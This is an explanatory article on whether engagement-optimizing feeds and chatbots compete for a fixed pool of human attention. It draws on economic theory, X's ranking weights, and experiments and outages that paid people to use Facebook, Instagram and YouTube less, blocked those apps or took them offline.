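# Do AI systems that optimize engagement compete for a fixed pool of human attention?

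## Attention, engagement and what a fixed pool would mean

Media, apps and other products compete for attention, meaning people's time and mental effort, and several kinds of AI system now do too. A recommender system chooses and orders the items a person sees, usually by predicting how the person will react. The feeds of Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X all depend on one. An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot that people use mainly for tasks, information and advice, while an AI companion is a chatbot designed or used mainly for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. The companies behind these products track engagement, which is measured use such as minutes spent, clicks, replies or return visits, and many earn more when it rises. If the total attention available to these products is fixed, their competition is zero-sum, meaning one system can gain minutes only if its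 rivals lose them.

Whether AI systems compete for a fixed pool of attention affects what a company can afford to do for its users. Suppose a company makes its feed less gripping and people spend half an hour less on it. The company loses money either way, but its users are hardly better off if they spend the half hour on a competitor's feed, whereas they benefit if they spend it sleeping or having dinner with friends.

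The economist Herbert Simon gave the scarcity of attention its best-known formulation in a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) excerpts at length. Simon's neighbours had bought their daughter a pair of rabbits, and the rabbits bred. Whether a world is rich in rabbits, Simon argued, depends on how much lettuce there is for them, so a rabbit-rich world is a lettuce-poor one. Information also uses something up, namely the attention of the people who receive it, and hence "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon noticed, too, who pays. Most of the cost of information falls on the recipient, and he suggested that his friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them once they counted the time they spent reading it. (The answer alarmed them, though not enough to make them cancel.)

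According to the same essay, a machine that handles information relieves an organization's attention only "if it listens and thinks more than it speaks". A chatbot that condenses ten web pages into a paragraph meets this condition, but a feed that always has another post ready does not. A chatbot that someone talks to for two hours every evening is a doubtful case at best.

Scarcity alone does not settle whether the competition is zero-sum. Simon counted garden flowers as well as lettuce among the things rabbits eat. The disagreement about AI systems is largely about whether a new product takes attention from older products (the lettuce) or draws on attention that none of them had used (the flowers).

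### How feeds and chatbots hold attention

A feed divides up attention by arithmetic. X (2026) describes the steps in the public documentation of its "For You" feed. Software gathers recent posts from accounts that the user follows, adds posts from strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before, and throws out duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, takes the user's history of likes, replies and shares as input and estimates the probability of fifteen reactions to each remaining post. The user might like it, reply to it, linger over it or follow its author, but might also mute, block or report. The system then computes

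score of a post = Σ (weight of a reaction × predicted probability of that reaction)

and puts the highest scores at the top. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog's reading of the code that X released in August 2026, gives weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, −234 for a report and 0.004 for each second that the model expects the user to spend looking. In an invented example, the model predicts a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply, ten seconds of viewing and a 0.01% chance of a report for a friend's holiday photograph, which scores about 0.12. For a provocative political post, it predicts a 4% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply, thirty seconds of viewing and a 0.05% chance of a report, and the post scores about 0.22. The political post ranks first, although the user is less than half as likely to like it and five times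 as likely to report it. The real system adjusts scores further after this sum, so the example shows only the general form of the calculation.

The weight on seconds is small, but it can still matter because likes are rarely certain. By JOPR's arithmetic, it takes 125 seconds of expected viewing to match a like that is certain to happen. A 2% chance of a like adds only 0.01 to the score, the same as 2.5 seconds of expected viewing.

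When X, then called Twitter, published ranking code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, described it as a standard engagement-prediction system, like those of most major platforms. Narayanan was pleased that the formula seemed to leave out time spent looking at a post, because a system that rewards it will promote trashy posts that people stare at but would never choose to share. By 2026, X's formula included it. X has also changed weights in the other direction. *X AI Algorithm Update*, a commentary on each code release by an X user called Mick, put the penalty for a predicted "not interested" at 43.2 in August 2026 and 55.72 in December. If that reading is right, X is not simply trying to maximize the time people spend on it now, as a company may well accept less use in the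 short term to keep a user for longer.

A chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far rather than ranking existing posts, so the reply always concerns what the person has just brought up. The conversation has no set end, and a reply that closes with a question or an offer of further help invites another turn. Memory features store details from earlier sessions, such as an upcoming job interview or a sister's name, and add them to the text from which the model generates its next reply. This makes the chatbot more useful but also harder to leave, because a rival's product starts without those details. Companion apps often add a lasting character with a name and a manner, and some message the user first.

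Training can push in the same direction. If a developer trains a model on signs that users enjoyed a conversation or continued it, the model will learn whatever behavior kept them talking, whether or not the developer wanted it. For an assistant, though, long sessions are an ambiguous sign. Someone who gets a tax question answered in two minutes may come back tomorrow because the answer came so quickly.

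Use becomes revenue in two main ways. Advertising is the more direct, since each extra minute on a feed is room for more ads. The user pays no money and puts up with the ads instead, and the price turns out to deter people very little. Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, use a test that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has run since 2013, in which a random group of users sees no ads at all. Compared with that group, people who see the usual number of ads spend only 2.0 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.62 minutes less on Instagram. By the same estimates, showing 10% more ads on Facebook would cut time there by just under 1%. (These economists worked for Meta in an antitrust case, about which more below.)

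A flat subscription brings in the same amount whether the customer uses a chatbot for ten minutes or ten hours, and each additional reply uses computing power that the company has to pay for. The company therefore has little reason to want long sessions for their own sake. It does have a reason to encourage regular use, because customers who stop opening an app eventually stop paying for it. A company that sells ads beside free chatbot conversations has much the same incentive to lengthen sessions as the owner of a social media feed, although each minute of use costs it more to provide.

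### Four meanings of "fixed pool"

People who call attention a fixed pool may mean that the day is only so long, that people have a set amount of time for screens, that they have a set amount of time for one kind of product, or that the mind can attend to only so much. Some of these claims are much more plausible than others.

The length of the day is the safest of them. In Becker (1993), in *Nobel Lecture*, the economist Gary Becker called limited time the most fundamental constraint on what people do: economic growth multiplies goods and medicine lengthens lives, but everybody still gets 24 hours a day. The formal version is older. Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, proposed that households do not get satisfaction from goods directly. They combine goods with time to produce the things they want, as a playgoer combines a ticket with an evening. If T is all the time a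 person has, T_w the time at work and T₁, T₂ and so on the time that goes into each other activity, then

T₁ + T₂ + … + T_m = T − T_w

In Becker's model, sleep is one of the activities that take up time outside work. The full cost of any such activity is its price in money plus the value of the time it takes, so a free app can still have a high full cost. Becker merged the limits on time and money into a single constraint because people can often work less and earn less. Time spent on a feed can therefore come out of working hours too.

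The claim that people have a fixed budget of screen time is much stronger. It means that a person spends a set amount of time each day on screens, say six hours, and that a new app can only take time from other screen uses. Becker's equation doesn't imply this. If it were true, it would be because of people's habits, or how much screen use they can fit around jobs and children, and these can change.

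A still narrower idea is that people have a fixed budget for one kind of product, such as an hour a day for social media. A similar idea was at issue in the antitrust case in which Goodman and his co-authors worked for Meta. The US Federal Trade Commission, which brought the case, argued that Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat were in a separate market for keeping up with friends and family. Meta replied that it competes for people's time with all kinds of leisure, online and offline.

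Goodman and colleagues defend the broad view with a version of Becker's model. Suppose Facebook becomes less appealing to use, perhaps because it shows more ads. People spend less time there, and because they now have more spare time, each hour of it is worth a little less to them. Activities that take mostly time then become more attractive relative to those that take mostly money. YouTube gains, but so might cooking dinner or looking after a child, even though these serve different purposes from Facebook. This mechanism assumes that people cannot trade leisure for pay at a constant hourly rate. If they could, an hour would keep its value and the mechanism would disappear. Even then, activities that already fill much of the day would tend to take up much of any freed time. In the model, very different products can compete for the same time, but how much they do so has to be measured.

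The remaining meaning of attention concerns mental capacity rather than time. *Attention and Effort*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (1973), identified attention with mental effort, of which a person has a limited supply. Somebody driving through a city can hold a conversation, but normally breaks it off when preparing to turn into traffic, because the driving then demands more effort. The supply also varies, so even this pool has no constant size. A drowsy schoolboy has less attention to give, whereas one who reads a detective story during a lesson is giving his to the wrong thing.

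Mental capacity also has no convenient unit. Kahneman reported that attempts to measure it in bits per second had given results too inconsistent to be useful, and hoped that bodily signs of effort, such as widening pupils, might work better. *Is attention really effort?* (2018) objects that his book never clearly defines effort. Economists have kept the idea of scarcity. *The Economics of Attention* defines attention as the allocation of a "scarce, rivalrous mental resource", where "rivalrous" means that what one task uses is not available to another. But there may be more than one such resource. *On the Economy of the Human Processing System* sets out a model with several capacities. In models of this kind, two activities interfere with each other only to the extent that they use the same capacity.

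That would explain why a podcast goes well with washing up but badly with reading. It also means that attention can change when time spent does not. Somebody who puts the phone away during a film gives the film more attention, though the film lasts just as long. Apps record time, and companies mostly sell it, so nearly all the evidence is measured in minutes and mostly doesn't capture competition for mental effort within the same minute.

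### The diversion ratio

Economists describe rivalry between two products with a diversion ratio. When people spend less time on activity A, the diversion ratio from A to B is the share of the lost time that moves to B:

diversion ratio from A to B = minutes gained by B ÷ minutes lost by A

Goodman and colleagues define this ratio using small changes in price. It is the change in time spent on B divided by the change in time spent on A, with the sign reversed. In their model, the ratio is the same whether higher prices or more ads drive people away.

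In an invented example, a woman cuts her daily use of a video feed by 60 minutes, from 90 to 30. Her other activities change as follows.

| Where the time goes | Minutes gained | Diversion ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A rival feed | 15 | 25% |
| A chatbot | 5 | 8% |
| Other phone use | 10 | 17% |
| Offline time | 30 | 50% |
| Total | 60 | 100% |

The ratios must sum to one. Her day has 1,440 minutes both before and after the change, so the gains must equal the loss (15 + 5 + 10 + 30 = 60), and dividing both sides by 60 gives one. The ratios would also sum to one if all 60 minutes had gone to the rival feed or to sleep. The 24-hour version of the fixed pool is therefore true by arithmetic, and no experiment can test it because no pattern of behaviour could contradict it.

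The ratios sum to 100% only if the list of activities is complete and each minute is counted under one activity. The list has to include paid work (here it is part of offline time), or minutes that go to an extra shift will seem to disappear. Some ratios can also be negative. In *Where Does the Time Go?*, Oh Lam and Wallsten used records of every website that a panel of households visited over four years. They found that social media and streaming are substitutes, while social media and news are complements, meaning they rise and fall together. If the woman had been reaching news sites through her feed, she might now read 6 minutes less news. The ratio for news would then be −10%, and the others would have to sum to 110%.

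Multitasking makes time harder to account for. Becker assumed in a footnote that time serving two purposes at once can be fully divided between them in only one way. Usage statistics often count it twice. If the woman did all her scrolling while watching television, and now only watches television, her recorded time on the feed falls by 60 minutes and no other recorded time rises.

The other versions of the fixed pool can be tested, and her case contradicts them. If her total screen time were fixed, none of the 60 minutes would have gone offline, yet half of them did. If only her time on feeds were fixed, all 60 would have gone to the rival feed, which got 15. The half that went offline is an invented figure, but it is plausible. In the experiment that Goodman and his co-authors ran, 39% of the time people stopped spending on Facebook went to offline activities.

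Still, 25% for the rival feed may be a lot. If that feed had taken up 5% of the woman's time beforehand, it received five times the share expected from its size alone. This multiple, the indexed diversion ratio, shows how similar two products are to the people who use them, and a value above 1 marks an unusually close substitute. The plain ratio shows only where the minutes went, and offline time can receive half of them simply because it makes up most of the day.

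### A version that evidence can test

To test whether systems that companies tune for engagement compete for a fixed pool of attention, we need to know how much of the time one system loses goes to the others, and whether their combined total can grow by taking time from sleep, television, work or socializing.

In the example, the rival feed and the chatbot received 20 of the 60 minutes, or a third. If the same pattern holds in reverse, a system that gains an hour takes 20 minutes from its peers, which economists call business stealing, and adds 40 minutes to the group's total. A share of 100% would mean that the group competes for a fixed amount of time, while a share of zero would mean that its members are not rivals and each grows only by taking time from other activities.

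If the pool is fixed, people who lose access to one feed should spend most of the freed time on other feeds and chatbots. A popular new app or AI companion should take about as much time from older products as it gains, and the total time spent on all these products should stay roughly flat over years of new releases. The fixed-pool view would be weaker if the freed time went mainly to sleep, television or other people, or if the total jumped whenever a successful product arrived and fell back when one disappeared. A rise in the total while sleep or time with friends shrank would be especially strong evidence against the view, provided that both changes happened to the same people and not merely in the same years.

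The share depends on which products are counted in the group. If the woman's "other phone use" was a game built to keep her playing, 30 minutes stayed within the group and the share rises from a third to a half, with no change in her behaviour. Television is harder to classify, since an evening in front of one may now be spent watching YouTube. A wide enough definition of the group will make almost any competition look zero-sum, so a figure for the share is hard to interpret without a list of the products counted.

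What people do when they lose a feed is only indirect evidence about what a growing chatbot displaces, because the time a new product gains may not come from the activities people turn to when they lose one. The response may also depend on how the time is freed. A person paid to use an app somewhat less will give up the minutes that matter least, and may spend them differently from the minutes an outage takes away all at once.

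## Experiments that pay people to use an app less or block it

Three groups of economists have reduced or blocked randomly chosen people's use of Facebook, Instagram or YouTube and recorded what those people did on their phones instead. In all three studies, people spread the lost time over many apps, and no single rival received most of it. Estimates of the share of that time people spent off their phones range from roughly zero to more than 90%.

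### An hourly payment for using an app less

Goodman and colleagues ran the payment experiment behind the 39% figure above in June 2023. They recruited 3,500 adult American users of Facebook and 2,768 of Instagram. All had Android phones, because the researchers could not measure time in other companies' apps on iPhones. Participants installed software that recorded their minutes in each app. For four weeks, a random half of each group could earn $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram, compared with their heaviest recent week, up to $125 a week. The other half got a fixed $15 to $25 a week. Payments depended on Meta's own records, which include use on other devices, so nobody could earn money by switching from the Facebook app to Facebook on a laptop.

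The paid Facebook group spent 56 minutes a day less on the app than the unpaid group, and the paid Instagram group 35 minutes less, after the economists weighted the sample to resemble the two apps' users overall. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's ruling in Meta's antitrust case, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), describes the same experiment, rounds the sample to 6,000 people and puts the fall in use at about two thirds. Part of the gap between the paid and unpaid groups came from the unpaid participants, whose use rose by 14% on Facebook and 19% on Instagram once the experiment began, possibly because a dashboard now showed them how long they spent there. After the payments stopped, the paid group used the apps no more than the unpaid group did, so they had not just postponed their scrolling until July.

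The table shows where the lost time went, with the indexed ratios from the ruling beside the plain shares. A dash means the court reported no index for that row. The court said no other app had an index much above 1.

| Where the time went | Share of lost Facebook time | Index | Share of lost Instagram time | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off the phone | 39.3% | – | 29.2% | – |
| YouTube | 8.4% | 2.1 | 18.9% | 2.5 |
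| Web browser | 9.5% | – | 18.3% | 1.6 |
| Meta's other app (Instagram or Facebook) | 5.0% | 4.0 | 13.4% | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 4.7% | 2.7 | 10.5% | 2.7 |
| Snapchat | 0.7% | 1.9 | 2.2% | 2.1 |
| Games | 14.5% | – | 2.9% | – |
| All other apps | 17.9% | – | 4.7% | – |

Among Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, the other four gained 19% of the time that Facebook lost and 45% of the time that Instagram lost. Including games raises these shares to 33% and 48%. The true shares may be a little higher, since people can also reach these services through a browser. But even all other phone apps together gained only 61% of the lost Facebook time and 71% of the lost Instagram time. The pool would look fixed only if nearly all the remaining time had gone to other screens.

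Some of this time surely went to other screens. Goodman and colleagues label the top row "offline time", but they calculated it by subtracting time on the phone from 24 hours, so it includes watching Netflix on a television or YouTube on a laptop. The standard errors also imply wide 95% confidence intervals, about 21% to 58% for Facebook and 0% to 59% for Instagram, so it is possible that almost none of the lost Instagram time moved off the phone.

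### Large gains and close substitutes

The index divides an app's share of the lost time by its share of time beforehand, so an app can have a high index and a tiny gain, as Snapchat does. The court's ratios agree closely with the minutes in the paper if we calculate both shares from time on other phone apps. According to Goodman and colleagues, people in the Instagram experiment had been spending about 375 minutes a day on other phone apps, including 5.7 minutes (1.5%) on Snapchat. When the paid group cut Instagram by 35 minutes, 25 minutes went to other phone apps. Snapchat gained 0.8 of those minutes, or 3.1%, which gives an index of about 2.1. By this measure Snapchat is an unusually close substitute for Instagram, even though it gained less than a minute a day. That gain is also statistically indistinguishable from zero, so Snapchat's index is less reliable than TikTok's or YouTube's.

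Games, by contrast, took more of the lost Facebook time than any other kind of app, about eight minutes a day, but people in that experiment had already been playing for 74 minutes a day. Calculated the same way, the index for games is about 1.1. Facebook's users turned to games because they already played them a lot, and there is little sign that they see games as much like Facebook.

The same calculation for time off the phone gives an index of roughly 0.5. Time off the phone had made up about three quarters of the day outside Facebook, but it received only 39% of the time Facebook lost. Sleep accounts for a good part of the three quarters, yet removing eight hours of sleep raises the index only to about 0.6. People who scroll less are still much more likely than chance to do something else on the phone.

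### How Becker's theory fared

The experiment was also a test of a prediction that Goodman and colleagues derive from Becker's model of time. They define the time-intensity of an activity as the part of its full cost that consists of time:

time-intensity = v ÷ (v + a + p)

Here v is the value of a minute of spare time, a is the annoyance of the ads seen in that minute, and p is the price in money. A free app with few ads has a time-intensity close to one, while an expensive outing's is much lower. The model predicts that more of the time no longer spent on the app will go to activities that already fill much of people's leisure, and to those that are more time-intensive than average, since each hour of spare time is now worth less.

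To tell the two effects apart, the economists compare gains in minutes with gains in percent. In their model, larger activities gain more minutes, but an activity's size does not affect its percentage gain relative to other activities. When people cut Facebook, time off the phone rose by only 2% and time on games by 11%, so both gained many minutes mainly because they already took up a lot of time. Time on YouTube rose by 21%, on TikTok by 27% and on Instagram by 40%.

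The prediction about size held up, but this was unsurprising because, according to the paper, economists already knew that diversion to a product tends to rise with its share of consumption. The prediction about time-intensity is the distinctive one, and the evidence for it is weaker because the experiment did not measure time-intensity. The economists infer it from the large percentage gains of TikTok and YouTube. They reason that these apps work differently from Facebook, so something other than similar features must make them close substitutes.

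That premise is doubtful. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Americans spend only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at content from friends. Most of the rest goes to short videos from strangers, which are nearly identical to those on TikTok and YouTube Shorts. Those figures come from January 2025, a year and a half after the experiment, but Facebook had introduced such videos in 2021. People may well have moved to TikTok because it does the same thing. Phone games also fit the theory poorly. Many are free and take up hours, yet their use rose by only 11% in the Facebook experiment and by a statistically insignificant 2% in the Instagram one.

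### The experiment as evidence for Meta

John List, one of the paper's authors, was Meta's expert witness in the antitrust case. According to the paper's disclosure, all nine authors worked on Meta's behalf in the litigation, and some of the research appeared there first, although Meta did not fund the paper. Four of them work for Compass Lexecon, an economic consultancy. Meta had an interest in a finding of high diversion to YouTube, games and dinner because it supported the company's defence.

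The court ruled for Meta and called this experiment the best single piece of evidence about what people consider alternatives to Facebook and Instagram. The Federal Trade Commission had offered no measurements of substitution of its own. It objected that a monopolist's product is already worse than it would be under competition, so users are more willing to leave if it gets even worse, which makes the company seem to face more competition than it does. The court thought this was a minor problem here because ads, the main way Meta could have made its apps worse, hardly change how much people use them. It also conceded that a four-week payment is not the small, lasting price rise used in antitrust tests.

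Goodman and colleagues compare their results with an extreme version of the commission's view, in which Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat are perfect substitutes for each other and nothing else can replace them. In that case, 92% of lost Facebook time should go to Instagram and 95% of lost Instagram time to Facebook. In the experiment, the shares were 5% and 13%. The commission's position doesn't require such complete substitution, because products can form a separate market in law without capturing all of each other's losses. But the results are a fair refutation of the idea that people have a fixed daily budget of time for keeping up with friends online.

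List also studied eighteen weeks of phone records from nearly 50,000 people who were not paid to cut back. When they spent less time on Facebook or Instagram, YouTube tended to gain more time than any other single app, followed by TikTok. Other changes in people's lives could have produced that pattern, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment, but it suggests that the payments did not create the ranking.

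### Blocking an app on students' phones

In spring 2021 the economist Guy Aridor, who had no connection with the case, ran an experiment without help from the app companies. Aridor recruited students and others, mostly through university laboratories, and paid them $50 each to install parental-control software on their Android phones. The software blocked Instagram for 124 of them and YouTube for 127, for either one or two weeks, and blocked neither app for a control group of 123. Participants knew they might lose a non-essential app but learned which one only two hours beforehand. *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy* (Aridor 2025) reports that people in both the Instagram and YouTube groups shifted to several categories of app and, to a substantial extent, to non-digital activities.

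*Market Definition in the Attention Economy* (Aridor, 2022), a working-paper version, has the fullest figures. People who lost access to Instagram spent 22.7% more time on other social apps. They also spent about 10% more time on communication apps such as WhatsApp, though this increase was only marginally significant. People who lost access to YouTube spent 15.1% more time on social apps but showed no clear change in their use of other entertainment apps. App-store categories seem to be a poor guide to which apps compete, because different people use the same app for different purposes. Among participants who used Instagram, 47% said they used it to keep up with friends and 37% for entertainment. Among those who used TikTok, 92% said they used it for entertainment.

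Phone use fell by an estimated 16 minutes a day without Instagram and 51 minutes without YouTube, the latter about as much time as people had been spending on YouTube. Kellogg Insight's *If Your Favorite App Disappeared, How Would You Spend That Time?* (2023), an account of an earlier draft, gives 27 and 44 minutes, which suggests that the estimates are unsettled. Expressed as diversion ratios, 73% to 82% of the lost Instagram time moved off the phone, depending on the estimation method, as did 93% or 94% of the lost YouTube time.

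These figures come from a small sample. When Aridor calculated them directly from minutes, the 95% interval ran from 26% to 94% for Instagram and from 71% to 95% for YouTube. Aridor also set negative estimates to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 100%. This removes some noise but would hide any app that people use less when they lose access to Instagram.

In Aridor's experiment, the software blocked apps only on phones, so participants could still use them on a computer. Many agreed to install an extension that tracked their use of the Chrome browser there. Those whose phones blocked YouTube watched about nine minutes more of it a day on the computer. Their total computer time rose by an estimated 18 minutes, but the margin of error was so wide that the true increase could be zero or more than 40 minutes. Aridor describes the shift to computers as minimal, which may be right, but the data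 don't rule out a large one. Surveys of what people did away from their devices were inconclusive.

Habit affected which apps people switched to. Participants who lost Instagram mostly turned to apps they already used, while those who lost YouTube also spent about three and a half minutes a day on newly installed apps. According to Kellogg Insight, Aridor's model implies that without habit, people would have spent about 30% less of their time on the prominent social and entertainment apps. Part of the apparent competition between the big apps may therefore come from people opening the apps they are used to.

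### Deactivating accounts before the 2020 election

The largest of these experiments ran for the six weeks before the 2020 American presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had been spending at least 15 minutes a day on the app in question. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for all six weeks. They offered the rest, the control group, $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone had the experience of leaving. The comparison therefore covers the remaining five weeks. On a typical day in that period, 15% to 20% of the deactivation group used the app, compared with about 90% of the control group.

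According to the paper's summary, most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, went to other smartphone apps. The detailed results support the claim about Facebook. Deactivating it cut use of the Facebook app by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9 minutes, so about three quarters of the freed time went to other apps. Instagram gained four minutes, and TikTok, YouTube, Twitter, Snapchat and web browsers each gained a few minutes or less.

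The claim about Instagram is less well supported. Deactivation cut use of the Instagram app by 20 minutes and had a small, statistically insignificant effect on total app use. All of that time may have gone to other apps, but total use could also have changed by an amount too small for the study to detect. The tracking data also cover only the 29% of the Facebook sample and 25% of the Instagram sample who accepted a further payment to have their phones monitored and supplied enough usable records.

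Before and after the deactivation, participants said how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Allcott and colleagues combined the three answers into an index and measured changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of about 0.03 to 0.09. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, and the reported p-value of 0.016 implies an interval of about 0.01 to 0.07.

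The Instagram result is less secure than that interval suggests. The experiment tested 61 outcomes, most of them political, so some would look significant by chance. After correcting for this, the adjusted p-value is 0.002 for Facebook and 0.14 for Instagram, well above the 0.05 threshold the researchers had set in advance. In an unplanned analysis, the improvement from leaving Instagram was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations. This fits a common worry about Instagram, but it needs to be tested in a study designed to examine it.

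Even the Facebook effect is small. Averaged over both apps and all three questions, the improvement is equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". A review that the researchers cite found that psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average, more than four times the effect of leaving Facebook.

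If people who left Instagram felt slightly better while spending just as long on their phones, the benefit cannot have come from extra sleep or time with other people. It would have to come from differences between Instagram and the apps that replaced it. Moving from one feed to another would then improve or worsen people's mood even when their total phone time stays the same. The Instagram estimate is too uncertain to establish this, but the possibility is worth testing.

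Meta also took part in this research. It employed several of the authors, drew the sample and deactivated the accounts. The academics worked unpaid and had the final say over the plan, the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. The finding that people felt better without Meta's products was inconvenient for the company.

### Why the estimates of offline time differ

| Experiment | What happened to the app | Share of lost time that left the phone |
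|---|---|---|
| Goodman and colleagues, Facebook, 2023 | Payment of $4 for each hour cut | 39% |
| Goodman and colleagues, Instagram, 2023 | Payment of $4 for each hour cut | 29% |
| Aridor, Instagram, 2021 | Blocked on the phone | 73% to 82% |
| Aridor, YouTube, 2021 | Blocked on the phone | 93% to 94% |
| Allcott and colleagues, Facebook, 2020 | Account deactivated | About 25% |
| Allcott and colleagues, Instagram, 2020 | Account deactivated | No detectable share |

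Chance and differences between the apps may explain some of this disagreement. The highest figure comes from the only study that blocked YouTube, and long videos may have different substitutes from a feed of photographs. For Instagram, the intervals from Aridor and from Goodman and colleagues overlap between 26% and 59%, so chance could account for much of the gap between their estimates. The two Facebook figures, from large experiments three years apart, are fairly close. They suggest that between a quarter and two fifths of lost Facebook time is spent off the phone, while the share for Instagram remains poorly known.

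Two of the experiments removed the app and the third paid people to cut back, but this difference cannot explain most of the spread, because the two that removed the app gave the lowest and the highest figures in the table. It might explain some of the spread, since people who were paid could keep the minutes they valued most, while removal also took away posts and groups they cared about, which may be harder to replace on a phone. Aridor points out that when an app disappears, everyone who uses it has to find something else to do, whereas a small increase in its cost moves only those who were nearly indifferent. But the payments were not a small increase, as they were large enough to remove most of the use.

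How thoroughly each experiment removed the app may matter more. Aridor's participants could still use Instagram and YouTube on a laptop, and some did, but that time counts as time off the phone. Deactivation closed the account on every device, so it also freed the time people had been spending on Facebook at a computer. The phone trackers could not show what replaced that time. None of the experiments measured television.

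The samples were also very different. Participants in the payment experiment spent about seven hours a day on their phones, and many were middle-aged people who played games. Aridor's participants were mostly students. In the election study, fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment. Who takes part can change the results considerably. Goodman and colleagues estimated that 21% of lost Instagram time went to Facebook before weighting, but only 13% after they weighted the sample to correct for a surplus of people who used both apps.

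Conditions in autumn 2020 may have lowered the estimates from that period, but they probably weren't the main reason the estimates disagree. The pandemic had closed off many other ways to spend free time, and an election gave people a reason to keep checking the news. Both would tend to keep people on their phones. But Aridor's experiment had the highest figures of all, and it took place the following spring, when the pandemic was still restricting daily life.

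None of the three experiments tracked chatbots separately, and the two older ones took place before the release of ChatGPT. They measure how feeds, video and games compete for time, and provide little direct evidence on whether people today would spend the freed time with an AI companion.

All three also removed an app from scattered individuals while their friends kept using it. Someone who loses Instagram alone has little reason to persuade friends to move to another app for a week or two. If everyone lost it for a long period, they might move together, so Aridor regards the estimates as a lower bound on how much people would switch to rival apps after an extended shutdown.

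## What happens when an app goes offline, is banned or arrives

An outage, a ban or the arrival of a new app affects whole populations at once. Many of the best figures on such events became public through the antitrust case *FTC v. Meta*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to break up Meta in December 2020, alleging that the company had illegally protected a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. After a six-week trial, Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta in November 2025.

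The FTC had to prove that Meta was a monopolist at the time of the trial, so the result depended on which apps counted as its competitors. With TikTok and YouTube included, Meta's apps had about 30% of the time Americans spent in the market, far too little for a monopoly. With TikTok but not YouTube, the FTC's expert put their share at 54%, and the court considered that too little as well. The FTC appealed. Meta asked the appeals court in August 2026 to uphold the ruling (MLex, *Meta urges US appeals court to affirm win in FTC's monopolization case*, 2026), and the FTC was still pressing to revive the case in October (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

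The court measured competition mainly by time spent. Market shares are normally calculated from sales, but these apps are free. Counting users works badly because many people use all of the big apps, which makes every company look about the same size. It would also count somebody who spends two minutes on Instagram and two hours on TikTok equally for both. Time also tracks advertising revenue, and the companies use it to compare their performance. Boasberg conceded that time exaggerates the importance of video apps, since watching a video takes longer than looking at a photograph. The FTC (2025) similarly argued in a post-trial brief that users value posts from friends highly, even though those posts take up little time.

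### Gains in percent and shares of lost time

The court considered four events in which an app suddenly became unavailable.

| Event | Duration | What happened to other apps |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube outage, 2018 | 90 minutes | Time on Facebook rose 7% |
| Outage of Meta's apps, October 2021 | Several hours | TikTok gained the most time, then YouTube |
| India's TikTok ban, from 2020 | Lasting | After nine months, time was up over 60% on Facebook and 150% on Instagram |
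| TikTok shutdown in the US, January 2025 | About half a day | Use rose 58% to 72% on Instagram and 10% to 12% on Facebook |

These percentages are easy to mistake for diversion ratios. A percentage gain compares an app's extra minutes with its own usual minutes, while a diversion ratio compares them with the minutes that the missing app lost. To convert one into the other, we need to know how much people used both apps:

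diversion ratio from A to B = percentage gain of B × (usual minutes on B ÷ minutes lost by A)

Suppose people in a country spend 60 minutes a day on TikTok until the government bans it, and their time on Instagram then rises by 150%. If they had been using Instagram for 4 minutes a day, it gains 6 minutes, or 10% of the lost TikTok time. If they had been using it for 20 minutes, it gains 30, or half. The same percentage gain can therefore mean that Instagram replaced a small or a large share of the time spent on TikTok.

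Time spent on Facebook rose by 7% during the YouTube outage. Facebook therefore received only 7% of the lost YouTube time if people normally spent equal time on the two, or 14% if they normally spent twice as much time on Facebook. This effect is smaller than Meta's reaction suggests. In an internal email, a Meta executive called the impact on Facebook "huge" and took it as proof that YouTube was already taking business from Facebook. Most of the gain seems to have come from extra people opening Facebook's mobile app, since its number of users rose by 6% and the average visitor stayed only about 1% longer.

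Facebook and YouTube were also less alike in 2018 than they are now. Facebook showed more posts from friends, and neither company had launched its copy of TikTok's short videos. The court reasoned that a similar outage today would probably send more people to Facebook. That is plausible, but the 2018 figures cannot show how many more.

### A few hours without Meta or TikTok

Meta's experts calculated each app's share of the total increase in use of other apps during the 2021 outage. Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok and less than half as much as YouTube, which conflicted with the FTC's view that Snapchat was Meta's closest outside competitor. Because Reels, Meta's short videos, were still new, the court inferred that people had gone to TikTok and YouTube to replace posts from friends.

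The comparison favours apps that were already popular, because it does not adjust for how much people used each app beforehand. In the payment experiment, Snapchat gained very few minutes but still had an index of about 2, and something similar may have happened during the outage. The calculation also leaves out time people spent off their phones. If people had spent 90% of the freed time asleep and the rest on other apps, each app's share of the increase could have been the same.

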